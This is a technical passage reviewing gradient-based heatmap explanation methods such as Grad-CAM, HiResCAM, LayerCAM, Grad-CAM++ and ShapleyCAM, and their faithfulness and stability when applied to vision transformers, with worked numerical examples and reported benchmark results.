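where tᵢ(j) is the score that patch i's own query gives to token j. The term a(0) s(i) ranks patches by their values alone, as the patch mean does, so the class token's gradient does not restore the missing factor a(i). The term with t(i) has the opposite sign from its counterpart in the patch mean. The sum over j comes from the class token's query and favors patches whose own queries match the tokens that support the class.

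Wall and colleagues compared both weightings on a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, using four kinds of token vector from every layer. Some maps highlighted the object, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. They do not present these examples as a benchmark, and one photograph is not enough to tell which weighting is more faithful.

### One weight per token

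Xue, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Vision Transformer for Lung Nodule Classification*, average gradients over channels instead of positions. Squeeze-and-excitation is a technique for rescaling feature channels, and the classification of lung nodules is a step in diagnosing lung cancer early. As Wall and colleagues describe the method, the weight of patch i is

w(i) = (1/D) Σₖ g(i,k)

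where D is the number of channels. The published formula then computes ReLU(Σᵢ w(i) A(i,k)). Taken literally, this adds up the positions and leaves one number per channel, which is not a heatmap. Wall and colleagues note that the paper doesn't explain in detail how the weighted tokens become an image. The table above uses one plausible reading, in which the weight of each token multiplies the sum of its activations.

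The paper calls this Grad-CAM, but w(i) estimates how the score would respond if every feature of one patch increased by the same amount, whereas the channel weight α(k) estimates how the score responds to one feature across the image. A uniform increase is an odd change to consider, because the channels hold different features with no common scale. In the example, patch 2 contributes 1.6 to the score but gets a value of −0.2, because its gradient of −1 in a channel that is inactive there outweighs its gradient of 0.8 in the active one.

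The token-wise value also depends on an arbitrary choice of sign. If channel 2 is stored with the opposite sign and later layers compensate, the network computes the same scores. The patch-mean, class-token and element-wise maps also stay the same, because activations and gradients change sign together, but the token-wise value of patch 2 changes from −0.2 to 1.8.

In a standard ViT-B/16, the weight w(i) is zero at every block output, so the formula has to be applied at a different layer. Layer normalization subtracts each token's mean, so adding the same number to all 768 channels of a token has no effect on the score. The residual additions carry the added number forward, but every later normalization removes it. Xue and colleagues don't specify which layer they use, according to Wall and colleagues, and their architecture is not standard, so their maps may avoid this problem.

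### HiResCAM

Element-wise weighting uses no average at all:

M(i) = Σₖ g(i,k) A(i,k)

Rachel Draelos and Lawrence Carin introduced it for convolutional networks, under the name HiResCAM, in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. They suggest that Grad-CAM's averaging step comes from the global average pooling in CAM, and they object to averaging in networks without that pooling.

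Their proof covers networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last feature map. Such a layer has a separate weight for every channel at every position, so the class score is

s = b + Σᵢ Σₖ w(i,k) A(i,k)

The gradient g(i,k) equals w(i,k), and the element-wise map before ReLU sums to s − b, so every position with a positive value raised the score. Grad-CAM averages the weights w(i,k) over all positions, so it can highlight a position whose own weights are all zero, as it does with patch 3 in the example. Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for either method in networks with several fully connected layers.

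To compare the methods, they trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer, without global average pooling, because with pooling both methods would have produced the same maps. They trained on 7,087 photographs and tested on another 1,449 from an extended version of PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 object classes. They then measured how far each heatmap was from the exact contributions of the positions. HiResCAM's distance was zero, which the proof already guaranteed. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both on the ResNet variant.

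Grad-CAM outlined the labelled objects better than HiResCAM. Its average overlap with them, measured as shared area divided by combined area, was 31.8 percent against HiResCAM's 29.1 percent on the ResNet variant, and 29.4 percent against 28.9 percent on the DenseNet variant. Draelos and Carin also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of heatmaps and collected 3,750 answers. Workers more often called Grad-CAM's map smoother or rounder in all 20 classes, and more often found it better focused on the object in 18.

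Draelos and Carin do not treat these results as evidence for Grad-CAM as an explanation method. A model may recognize trains by their tracks, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight the tracks and overlap poorly with the train. In their chest scan examples, which covered two findings in the lungs, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM gave the impression that the model had used the heart and the body wall.

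### Element-wise weighting in a vision transformer

The HiResCAM proof does not cover a vision transformer with a class token, because the score is not a linear function of the patch tokens. With mean pooling and a linear classifier, element-wise weighting and averaging the gradients over patches give the same map for the tokens included in the pooling.

At the pre-attention tokens of the last block, element-wise weighting does restore the attention weight on the value path. Patch i receives a(i) s(i), apart from terms caused by biases. In the previous section's three-patch example, this makes patch 1 fourteen times as bright as patch 3, which matches their contributions through the head.

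The key path is less reliable because the term it adds, a(i) (s(i) − s̄) t(i), depends on the attention score t(i), whose zero point is arbitrary. Raising all attention scores by the same amount leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes this term. In the same example, patch 2 contributes nothing and has a key-path gradient of −0.0855. The key path adds 0.21 to its value if its attention score is −2.41, but subtracts 0.22 if all scores are 5 higher.

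Moving the layer normalization's shift into the next layer's biases also changes the map. This change differs from patch to patch, unlike the change with the patch mean, so rescaling cannot remove it.

Element-wise weighting also gives a nearly blank map at the output of the second-to-last block, because each patch's products of activation and gradient sum to zero there. Only tiny values remain, caused by rounding and the small constant in the normalization, but the usual rescaling can amplify them into a vivid pattern. For a standard model with a class-token classifier, the methods compare as follows.

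| Layer | Patch mean | Class token | Token-wise | Element-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the second-to-last block | Usable | Usable | Blank | Blank |
| Pre-attention tokens of the last block | Usable | Usable | Usable | Usable |
| Output of the last block | Blank | Usable | Blank | Blank |

"Usable" means only that the values are not zero by construction.

Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024) attack vision transformers with a method that uses element-wise products to decide which patches to drop at random. According to Wall and colleagues, the method scores each patch by the norm of its products, which discards the sign, so strong evidence against the class also counts as important.

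### Positive gradients only: LayerCAM

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM* (2021), also keep a separate weight for every position but set negative gradients to zero:

M(i) = ReLU( Σₖ max(0, g(i,k)) A(i,k) )

They wanted usable maps from the early layers of a convolutional network, where the grid is finer, so they could combine rough object locations with precise detail. They tested the maps by using them to locate and segment objects, which does not measure faithfulness.

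In the four-patch example, LayerCAM and element-wise weighting agree because the only negative gradient is multiplied by an activation of zero. If channel 1 had an activation of 2 at patch 2, the element-wise value there would be −2 + 1.6 = −0.4. LayerCAM would still give 1.6 because it sets negative gradients to zero.

LayerCAM's rule of keeping only positive gradients is clear when activations are never negative, because a positive gradient then always marks support for the class. In a vision transformer, activations can be positive or negative, so the map no longer separates evidence for the class from evidence against it. For example, LayerCAM drops a channel with gradient −0.5 and activation −2, which would add 1 to the element-wise sum, but keeps a channel with gradient 0.5 and activation −2, which subtracts 1.

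### AttCAT for text

*AttCAT* (Qiang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) combines element-wise weighting with attention to explain text classifiers. For each token in each layer, it multiplies the features by their gradients, a step called CAT, then multiplies the result by the token's attention weights and averages over the heads. A token's final score is the sum over all layers. The method leaves out the ReLU, so words can count against a class. The formula refers only to "the attention weights of the i-th token", which could mean the weights the token gives or those it receives.

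The gradient of a token already reflects how much later layers attend to it, so the extra factor does not follow from decomposing the score, and the case for it is empirical. Qiang and colleagues explained the predictions of the language model BERT on six datasets, then deleted the highest-scoring words in steps of 10 percent and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability. A larger fall means the method found words the model depended on.

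| Dataset | CAT | AttCAT | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.352 | 0.371 | 0.354 |
| QQP (paraphrases) | 0.134 | 0.139 | 0.145 |
| MNLI (inference) | 0.157 | 0.164 | 0.159 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.409 | 0.457 | 0.418 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.421 | 0.473 | 0.439 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.406 | 0.528 | 0.421 |

AttCAT ranked first on five datasets, while CAT alone never beat the best of the other methods. Most of AttCAT's advantage therefore came from the attention factor. The experiments did not include a patch-mean version, so they provide no evidence about averaging. Qiang and colleagues left vision transformers to future work.

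An AttCAT example also shows the last-layer problem. For the sentence "i do not like this movie", AttCAT gives "not" a total of 0.72 towards a negative classification and "like" −0.37. But in the last of the 12 layers, every word scores 0.00. The paper attributes the fading scores in deep layers to token vectors becoming more alike. A simpler explanation for the last layer is that the gradient at every word is zero if the classifier uses only the class token.

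### Noise, redundancy and lost positions

The best argument for averaging is that it reduces noise. If a channel's gradients share one true value and differ between patches only by independent random errors, averaging over 196 patches makes the typical error 14 times smaller (the square root of 196). But if the gradients differ because the model uses the patches differently, averaging removes information. In the last block, some of the differences must be real, because attention weights the patches differently.

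Averaging maps computed from slightly altered tokens can also reduce noise without mixing positions. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) offers two versions of its method that do this. In its own benchmarks, these versions and the plain one all did well against six other methods.

Averaging can also help when several patches carry the same evidence. Suppose that in the four-patch example only the largest value of channel 2 counts, so that the score is

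s = A(1,1) − A(2,1) + 0.8 × maxᵢ A(i,2)

and that channel 2 is very slightly stronger at patch 2 than at patch 3. The score and all gradients are practically the same as before. But removing patch 2 now has almost no effect, because patch 3 takes over, while removing both lowers the score by 1.6. Element-wise weighting gives patch 2 all the credit, and the patch mean makes the two equally bright, which is a better description of this network. The patch mean still misses patch 1. Activations and gradients at a single input can't tell us which of the two networks we are looking at.

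Averaging did better when Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared both methods directly in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. They removed image patches from the model's attention computation, brightest first, and recorded the model's confidence. In a second test, they started with an empty image and restored the brightest patches first. The scores are the areas under the confidence curves.

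| Ranking of patches | Removal (lower is better) | Restoration (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.512 | 0.505 |

Grad-CAM's maps were also more diffuse, so sharper maps were not more faithful in these tests. Redundant evidence could explain the result, because the tests remove many patches together, but Poolpol and colleagues did not test this.

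The order reversed when they averaged the maps over all three classes and used absolute gradients, so that the maps could be compared with those from methods that ignore the class. HiResCAM then scored 0.421 on removal and Grad-CAM 0.475. The study covers one model, with 57 percent accuracy, and 116 test scans. The paper doesn't name the layer used for the two maps, and the choice of layer alone can make an element-wise map blank.

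## Grad-CAM++ and its closed-form weights

Element-wise weighting preserves differences between positions but doesn't produce a single weight per channel. Grad-CAM++, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed for convolutional networks in 2017, keeps one weight per channel but gives some positions more influence on it than others. To apply it to a vision transformer, users fold the patch tokens into a grid, as they do for Grad-CAM, and use the same formula. The formula assumes that activations are never negative and that the score is a piecewise linear function of them, but patch tokens generally meet neither condition.

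### Small and repeated objects

Grad-CAM's plain average makes small objects look fainter than large ones. Suppose a photograph shows a large dog and a small one. One channel responds to the large dog at 40 of the 196 positions, and another responds to the small dog at 4. Each channel's activation and gradient are 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere. The channel weights are then 40/196 = 0.204 and 4/196 = 0.020, so the small dog comes out ten times fainter, although the network responds equally strongly to each part of either dog.

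Grad-CAM++ drops the negative gradients and gives every remaining one a coefficient c(i,k):

α(k) = Σᵢ c(i,k) max(0, g(i,k))

For the two dogs, the ideal coefficient would be 1 divided by the number of active positions, which would make both channel weights equal to 1. Real gradients are not just 0 or 1, so the method needs a general rule for the coefficients.

### Deriving the coefficient

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, retrace the original derivation and criticize it. It starts from the requirement that the channel weights should reproduce the network's output Y for the class:

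Y = Σₖ α(k) S(k), where S(k) = Σᵢ A(i,k)

S(k) is the channel sum, the total of channel k over all positions. The derivation sets the ReLU on the gradients aside, inserts the formula for α(k) with gradients of Y, and differentiates both sides with respect to one activation A(i,k). It treats the coefficients as constants. With primes for derivatives with respect to that activation, the result is

Y′ = Σⱼ c(j,k) ∂Y/∂A(j,k) + S(k) c(i,k) Y″

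Differentiating once more, and keeping only derivatives with respect to the same activation, gives

Y″ = 2 c(i,k) Y″ + S(k) c(i,k) Y‴

and therefore

c(i,k) = Y″ / (2Y″ + S(k) Y‴)

Computing second and third derivatives for every activation would be expensive. Grad-CAM++ avoids this by setting Y = exp(s), where s is the class score before softmax. The chain rule then gives

Y″ = exp(s) (g² + s″)

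Y‴ = exp(s) (g³ + 3g s″ + s‴)

If only linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling follow the chosen layer, the score is piecewise linear in the activations. Except at the kinks, s″ and s‴ are zero, the factor exp(s) cancels, and only powers of the first gradient remain:

c(i,k) = g² / (2g² + g³S) = 1 / (2 + gS)

Here g stands for g(i,k) and S for S(k). The short form on the right is Lerma and Lucas's simplification. It holds wherever the gradient is nonzero, and where the gradient is zero, the coefficient has no effect.

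This result requires the exponential that the method applies to the network's output. A score that is linear in the features has zero second and third derivatives, so without the exponential the coefficient would be 0/0. All the curvature in the formula comes from the exponential.

### Problems with the derivation

Requiring the weights to reproduce Y gives one equation per class, with one unknown for every position and channel. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, that makes 196 × 512 = 100,352 unknowns, so infinitely many sets of coefficients satisfy the equation. The derivation reaches a single answer only by treating the coefficients as constants, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides with α held fixed, which gives α = 2x instead of the correct α = x. They also show that even with constant coefficients,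 the differentiation should produce cross terms between positions and channels, which the published equation lacks.

The resulting coefficients need not satisfy the equation they came from. In the 2 by 2 example from the start, channel 1 has activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and a gradient of 0.5 everywhere, channel 2 has activations (0, 2, 2, 0) and a gradient of −0.25 everywhere, and the score is 1, so Y = e. Both channels' activations sum to 4, which gives coefficients of 1/4 and 1. The weighted activations then sum to −2e without the ReLU on the gradients and 2e with it, and neither equals Y.

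The choice of exponential is also open. With exp(λs) in place of exp(s), for any positive λ, the same steps lead to

c(i,k) = 1 / (2 + λgS)

Lerma and Lucas see no particular reason to prefer λ = 1. One possible reason is that exp(s) is the numerator of the softmax, but the derivation leaves out the denominator, which also depends on the activations. The choice of λ affects how strongly the method corrects for an object's size. As λ approaches zero, every coefficient approaches 1/2 and the correction disappears.

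### What the coefficient does in a ReLU network

Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so S is never negative either. Only positive gradients enter the channel weight, so for these gradients gS is at least 0 and the denominator is at least 2. Every coefficient that contributes to the weight therefore lies between 0 and 1/2.

Within this range, the formula corrects for object size only if gS is large compared with 2. It works fairly well for the two dogs when the gradient is 1, but has almost no effect when the gradient is 0.001.

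| Method and gradient | Weight, large dog | Weight, small dog | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, g = 1 | 0.204 | 0.020 | 10 |
| Grad-CAM++, g = 1 | 0.952 | 0.667 | 1.4 |
| Grad-CAM++, g = 0.001 | 0.0196 | 0.0020 | 9.8 |

In practice gS seems to be small. Lerma and Lucas measured it at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 for one sample image. Most values of gS were between −0.2 and 0.15, and most coefficients were between about 0.48 and 0.53. The two ranges don't match exactly, since gS = −0.2 would give a coefficient of 0.56, but both imply coefficients near 1/2. The coefficients had a similar distribution over 10,000 images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers.

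A few values were extreme, reaching −1,398,101 and 559,241 over the whole dataset. Lerma and Lucas conclude that the formula is numerically unstable and see no reason why any position should be so important. But if the activations are non-negative, these extreme values don't affect the heatmap, because the denominator can approach zero only where the gradient is negative, and the ReLU sets negative gradients to zero. The instability therefore has little effect in the networks for which Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed the method.

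### The case for positive gradients alone

If nearly all coefficients are close to 1/2, the channel weight is approximately

α(k) ≈ ½ Σᵢ max(0, g(i,k))

Rescaling the heatmap removes the factor 1/2, which leaves Grad-CAM with its negative gradients set to zero. Lerma and Lucas call this version Grad-CAM+ and report that some software already uses it under the name Grad-CAM. They argue that Grad-CAM++ performs better than Grad-CAM because it drops negative gradients, and that the coefficients add little. The original Grad-CAM++ experiments support the first claim, since performance fell considerably when the method kept negative gradients.

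To test the argument, they multiplied each image by its heatmap, which darkens regions with low importance scores, and ran VGG-16 on the result. They used the 4,219 images for which the network had originally given the correct class a probability above 0.5. For each pair of methods, they took the ratio of the class probabilities on each image and averaged the ratios with a geometric mean, so 1 means equal performance.

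| Comparison | Gradients before softmax | Gradients after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM+ against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM+ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

With gradients taken after softmax, the two methods are also close on individual images, where the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.11. Before softmax, the standard deviation is 0.41, so a difference of about 50 percent in either direction is common for a single image. Softmax flattens out when a network is confident, which makes its gradients smaller and may bring the coefficients closer to 1/2. The claim of practical equivalence is therefore stronger for probabilities than for the class scores that Grad-CAM usually uses.

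Broad heatmaps also score better on the test because they leave more of the image visible. Channels with negative weights normally subtract from the map, so dropping them may broaden it and raise the score without making the explanation more faithful.

### Negative sums in patch tokens

In a vision transformer, a channel can be negative at most of the patches, so S can be negative while g is positive. The denominator 2 + gS can then cross zero at a position that contributes to the channel weight. When g = 0.25, it crosses zero at S = −8.

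| Channel sum S | 2 + gS | Coefficient | Amount added to the channel weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1/3 | 0.083 |
| −7.9 | 0.025 | 40 | 10 |
| −8.1 | −0.025 | −40 | −10 |

The average activation over 196 patches differs by only 0.001 between the last two rows. A barely visible change in the image could cause that difference and reverse the channel's influence on the whole heatmap, even if the gradient and the class score stayed almost the same.

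The crossing point is also partly arbitrary. Moving part of the layer normalization's shift into the next layer's biases changes a patch-mean map only by a constant, but it changes the Grad-CAM++ coefficients. A shift of 0.001 in one channel is enough to turn a coefficient of 40 into −40, so Grad-CAM++ can produce very different heatmaps for two networks that compute the same function.

How often gS comes near −2 depends on how the model uses its patches. For a mean-pooled model with a linear classifier, the gradient in channel k is w(k)/N at every position. The product is then

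gS = w(k) S(k)/N

which is exactly what the channel contributes to the class score. To reach −2, a channel with a positive class weight would have to lower the score by 2 on its own. That is unlikely if the score is a sum of many small contributions, as one would expect with the 1,024 channels of Swin-B, the "Base" size of Swin.

A class-token model lacks this safeguard. In the last block, the value path through one attention head gives patch i a gradient of a(i) m(k), where a(i) is the attention weight from the class token and m(k) is the same for all patches. If Ā(k) is the channel's average activation over the patches, then

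g(i,k) S(k) = N a(i) · m(k) Ā(k)

The first factor would be 1 if every patch received an attention weight of 1/N, but it is 19.6 for a patch that receives a tenth of the attention. Concentrated attention can therefore push a moderately negative product below −2, even though the formula contains only first gradients. The key path adds further terms, so this explains how the product can cross −2 but not how often it will.

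The closed form also leaves out the curvature terms s″ and s‴, which are not generally zero because a softmax, layer normalizations and GELU lie between the last block's pre-attention tokens and the class score. When the gradient is 0.01, g² is only 0.0001, so a curvature of the same size can cancel or double the numerator. The closed form then no longer equals the expression it was derived from. Methods such as ShapleyCAM compute actual second derivatives instead.

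### Where the equivalence fails

The four-patch example shows how signed activations affect both Grad-CAM++ and its simplified version. Flipping the sign of channel 1 changes its activations from (4, 0, 0, 0) to (−4, 0, 0, 0) and its gradients from (1, −1, 0, 0) to (−1, 1, 0, 0). The score stays the same if later layers compensate. Channel 2 keeps its activations of (0, 2, 2, 0) and gradients of (0, 0.8, 0, 0). All values below are from before the final ReLU.

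| Method | Sign of channel 1 | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch mean | Either | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Positive gradients | Original | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Positive gradients | Reversed | −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Original | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Reversed | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

With the original signs, both positive-gradient methods correctly make patch 1 the brightest, because they drop the gradient of −1 at patch 2, which would otherwise cancel the gradient at patch 1. Patch 3 is still as bright as patch 2.

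With the sign reversed, the two methods give opposite results for patch 1. Positive-gradient weighting multiplies the gradient of 1 at patch 2 by the negative activation at patch 1, so patch 1 is dark after the final ReLU. In Grad-CAM++, gS is −4 at patch 2, so the coefficient is −1/2 and the channel weight is negative. Patch 1 becomes brighter than before, which is the right answer here, but only because the negative weight happens to multiply a negative activation.

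Lerma and Lucas's argument thus requires gS to stay small compared with 2, which they checked on VGG-16. Even where this holds for patch tokens, the equivalence shows only that Grad-CAM++ behaves much like positive-gradient weighting. As with LayerCAM, dropping negative gradients has no clear justification when activations can be negative.

### A stability test on 100 images

*Does Explainability Transfer?* provides the most direct evidence of instability. In its main comparison of eight networks, Grad-CAM++ was much less stable than Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16. To rule out a coding error, the team reran both methods on 100 images with a small program in which only the weighting formula differed. They measured Max-Sensitivity, the largest change in a heatmap when the input is changed slightly, using three altered copies of each image.

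The networks include PVT-v2, which reduces the number of positions that attention compares, and MobileViT, which combines convolutions with attention. EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with a linear form that needs less computation. The last column gives the number of images for which Grad-CAM++ produced a constant map. The study treats the result for these images as undefined.

| Network | Grad-CAM, median | Grad-CAM++, median | Grad-CAM++, mean | Grad-CAM++, worst | Constant maps |
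|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 | 2.03 | 18.1 | 523 | 12 |
| Swin-B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 1.7 | 0 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.53 | 11.5 | 78 |
| MobileViT | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 1.7 | 0 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 276 | 23,000 | 16 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 1.94 | 70 | 10 |

On ViT-B/16, the median for Grad-CAM++ was more than eight times that for Grad-CAM, so the typical image was affected. The mean was also high, and would still be about 12 or 13 without the worst image. On EfficientViT-B1, however, a single image accounts for nearly all of the mean, and Grad-CAM++ was slightly more stable than Grad-CAM at the median.

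Plain Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 had a mean of 1.94 in the main comparison but 0.27 in the rerun, a difference the study attributes to the choice of library and target layer. Grad-CAM++ was less stable than Grad-CAM both times, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Why Grad-CAM++ was unstable

*Does Explainability Transfer?* attributes the failure to global attention, using the coefficient with second and third derivatives. It argues that global attention lets every token affect every other. Many third-derivative terms of different signs can then cancel the second-derivative term and bring the denominator close to zero. If attention were limited to small windows, only a few terms would matter, and the denominator would stay positive.

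This explanation does not fit the layers in the experiment. For every network except ViT-B/16, the heatmaps came from the final feature map, which lies after the last attention layer. Attention in MaxViT-S or Swin-B can affect the activations in that map, but it cannot couple them between the map and the score. The sum in the denominator also doesn't measure coupling. It is the total of one channel's activations, 49 in both networks, and is multiplied by the third derivative at a single position.

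Library code doesn't normally compute these derivatives either. The TorchCAM library's Grad-CAM++ code (Fernandez, *Source code for torchcam.methods.gradient*) squares and cubes the first gradient of the pre-softmax score. AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images, uses Grad-CAM code adapted from pytorch-grad-cam. This code detaches the stored gradients from the computation graph, so a weighting function that uses only the stored values can't differentiate them again.

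The running times in *Does Explainability Transfer?* also suggest that its main comparison used the closed form. That comparison used pytorch-grad-cam, and Grad-CAM++ averaged 24.0 milliseconds per explanation, while Grad-CAM averaged 26.5. Computing second and third derivatives for tens of thousands of activations would have taken much longer. If the rerun also used the closed form, the instability cannot have come from higher derivatives canceling, because the program never computed any. The denominator may still have approached zero because of gS.

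TorchCAM also departs from the published formula, which multiplies g³ at one position by the sum of the channel's activations. TorchCAM instead multiplies g³ by the activation at each position, then adds up the products. The two versions agree if the gradient is the same everywhere, as it is under mean pooling with a linear classifier. They can differ considerably on class-token models, so two programs that both offer Grad-CAM++ may draw different heatmaps for the same image. TorchCAM also adds 10⁻⁸ to the denominator. If all gradients in a channel are around 0.00001, this constant outweighs the rest of the denominator and reduces a coefficient of about 1/2 to about 0.01.

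The way each network computes its score may also explain the difference, though nobody appears to have tested this. With mean pooling and a linear classifier, gS is the channel's contribution to the score and should rarely come near −2. ResNet-50, Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MobileViT end this way, and none produced a constant map. The other four end differently. ViT-B/16 uses a class token, and the versions of MaxViT and EfficientViT in timm, the library that supplied the benchmark's networks, have an extra hidden layer between pooling and the final classifier. VGG-16 also has a nonlinear ending, but its coefficients stayed near 1/2, so a nonlinear ending is not enough. The channel sums must also be able to become negative.

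The 78 constant maps on MaxViT-S may have arisen without a zero denominator. As long as the denominators are positive, Grad-CAM++ gives no channel a negative weight. If the activations of the weighted channels are mostly negative, their weighted sum can be negative at all 49 positions, and the final ReLU sets the whole map to zero. A very large coefficient on a channel that is negative everywhere can have the same result. The one MaxViT-S example in *Does Explainability Transfer?* is nearly empty, which fits both possibilities.

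Running the same images with every coefficient fixed at 1/2 would separate the two causes. If the constant maps and the instability remained, they would come from dropping negative gradients among signed activations. If they disappeared, the denominator would be the cause.

*CageViT* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) successfully uses Grad-CAM++ alongside a transformer and avoids these problems, because the heatmaps come from a small convolutional network that processes the image first. The formula is therefore never applied to transformer tokens. The heatmaps are used to choose the 20 percent of patches that the transformer processes as separate tokens, and the rest are merged into a few summary tokens. The correct class is unknown when the patches are chosen, so the method averages the maps for the nine most probable classes, weighted by confidence. The largest model reached 83.4 percent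 accuracy on ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues report that a convolutional network with only about 50 percent accuracy is good enough to guide the selection. Choosing useful patches is less demanding than explaining a decision, since it only requires a rough map that covers the object.

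## ShapleyCAM and weights from true second derivatives

The Grad-CAM++ coefficient contains only powers of first gradients, so it leaves out the curvature that the later layers of a vision transformer give the score. ShapleyCAM computes actual second derivatives. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) derives the method from the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a result among contributors who depend on each other.

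### Dividing a score among interacting inputs

Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. The contributors, called players, join a game one at a time. Each player's Shapley value is the change in the result when that player joins, averaged over all possible joining orders. This is the only rule that meets all four of these conditions: a player who never changes the result gets nothing, interchangeable players get equal shares, the shares add up to the whole result, and a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's shares in each game.

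Suppose y = pq, with p = 2 and q = 3, and an absent factor counts as zero. The first factor to join adds nothing, and the second adds 6. Each factor joins second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 3. Gradient times activation gives each factor 2 × 3 = 6, a total of 12 for a score of 6. It counts the product twice because each gradient measures the effect of one factor with the other already present.

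In Cai's version of the game, each player is one position in the feature map, with all its channels, and removing a player sets those activations to zero. With 196 patches there are about 10⁵⁹ combinations of players, far too many to try, so Cai replaces the score with a simple approximation around the current activations and calculates the Shapley values of that approximation exactly. *Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had already based heatmaps for convolutional networks on the Shapley value.

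If the approximation is linear, the value of position i is Σₖ g(i,k) A(i,k), which is the element-wise map of HiResCAM. Averaging the gradients over positions then gives Grad-CAM. Both methods therefore have a Shapley interpretation, but only for the linear approximation. For the product above, this approximation gives a score of −6 when both factors are zero, so the two shares add up to 12.

### The second-order formula

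A quadratic approximation can describe products of two activations. Let A be the list of all activations and H the Hessian, the table of second derivatives for every pair of activations. A quadratic score has the form

f(A) = b + c · A + ½ A · HA

where b is the score at zero and c is a list of fixed coefficients. The linear part divides itself among the activations. The Shapley value splits each product of two activations equally between them, so activation n gets

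A(n) [ c(n) + ½ (HA)(n) ]

The gradient of the score is g = c + HA. Replacing c with g − HA turns the share into

A(n) [ g(n) − ½ (HA)(n) ]

Cai derives the same formula from a second-order Taylor expansion around the actual activations. The shares of all channels at a position add up to its Shapley value. If two channels at the same position interact, their whole product counts toward that position's value.

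For y = pq, the gradient is (3, 2), and HA is also (3, 2). The bracket is therefore 1.5 for p and 1 for q, which gives the correct shares, 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × 1 = 3.

### Computing the weights

For the 196 patch tokens of ViT-B/16, H would have 150,528 rows and as many columns, and would take about 91 gigabytes at four bytes per number. ShapleyCAM needs only the product HA, the rate at which the gradient changes when all activations grow in proportion. In the example, making p and q 1 percent larger changes the gradient from (3, 2) to (3.03, 2.02). Dividing the difference by 0.01 gives HA = (3, 2), the same as the original gradient.

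Software for neural networks can calculate this rate without forming H:

1. A forward pass stores the activations A.
2. A backward pass computes the gradients g and keeps a record of how they depend on A.
3. The program multiplies each gradient by a fixed copy of its activation and adds up the products.
4. A second backward pass differentiates this sum with respect to A, which gives HA.

Every activation now has its own weight, W(i,k) = g(i,k) − ½ (HA)(i,k). Standard ShapleyCAM averages these weights over positions and then proceeds like Grad-CAM:

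M(i) = ReLU( Σₖ α(k) A(i,k) ), where α(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ W(i,k)

The ShapleyCAM-H variant skips the average and multiplies each activation by its own weight. Only this variant displays the Shapley values of the quadratic approximation. Cai defends averaging by arguing that gradients can be noisy or vanish, while activations preserve the layout of the image. This argument is weaker for transformers because attention has already mixed information between patches.

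The extra backward pass adds relatively little running time. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, ShapleyCAM took 40 minutes with ResNet-50 and Grad-CAM took 30. Score-CAM, which runs the network again for every channel, took more than 32 hours. Cai gives no running times for transformers.

A model with a class token also requires deciding whether that token is a player. If it is not, its row in the fixed copy from step 3 must be all zeros, or HA will also include the interactions between the patches and the class token.

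### The score that ShapleyCAM differentiates

Cai does not use the plain class score s but a combination called ReST (residual softmax target-class):

R = s + ln P

where P is the probability of the class after softmax. The plain score can highlight a competing class. In one photograph with a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" also lit up the boxer. The probability avoids this, but its gradient almost vanishes when the network is very confident, as ResNet-18 was about an axolotl, with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. ReST keeps a usable gradient in both cases.

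In a convolutional network whose plain score is piecewise linear in the activations, the Hessian H is zero except at the kinks, so ShapleyCAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM. With ReST, H is generally not zero, but all the curvature comes from the softmax.

This correction can be small, as an example with two classes shows. Suppose the network ends in global average pooling and a linear layer without a bias, and the two classes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Let α₁ and α₂ be a channel's Grad-CAM weights for the plain scores of the two classes. The first gradient of ReST gives the channel a weight of 1.1α₁ − 0.1α₂, and the second-order formula gives about 1.2α₁ − 0.2α₂. The correction makes the map contrast the two classes slightly more, but it does not come from interactions between positions inside the network.

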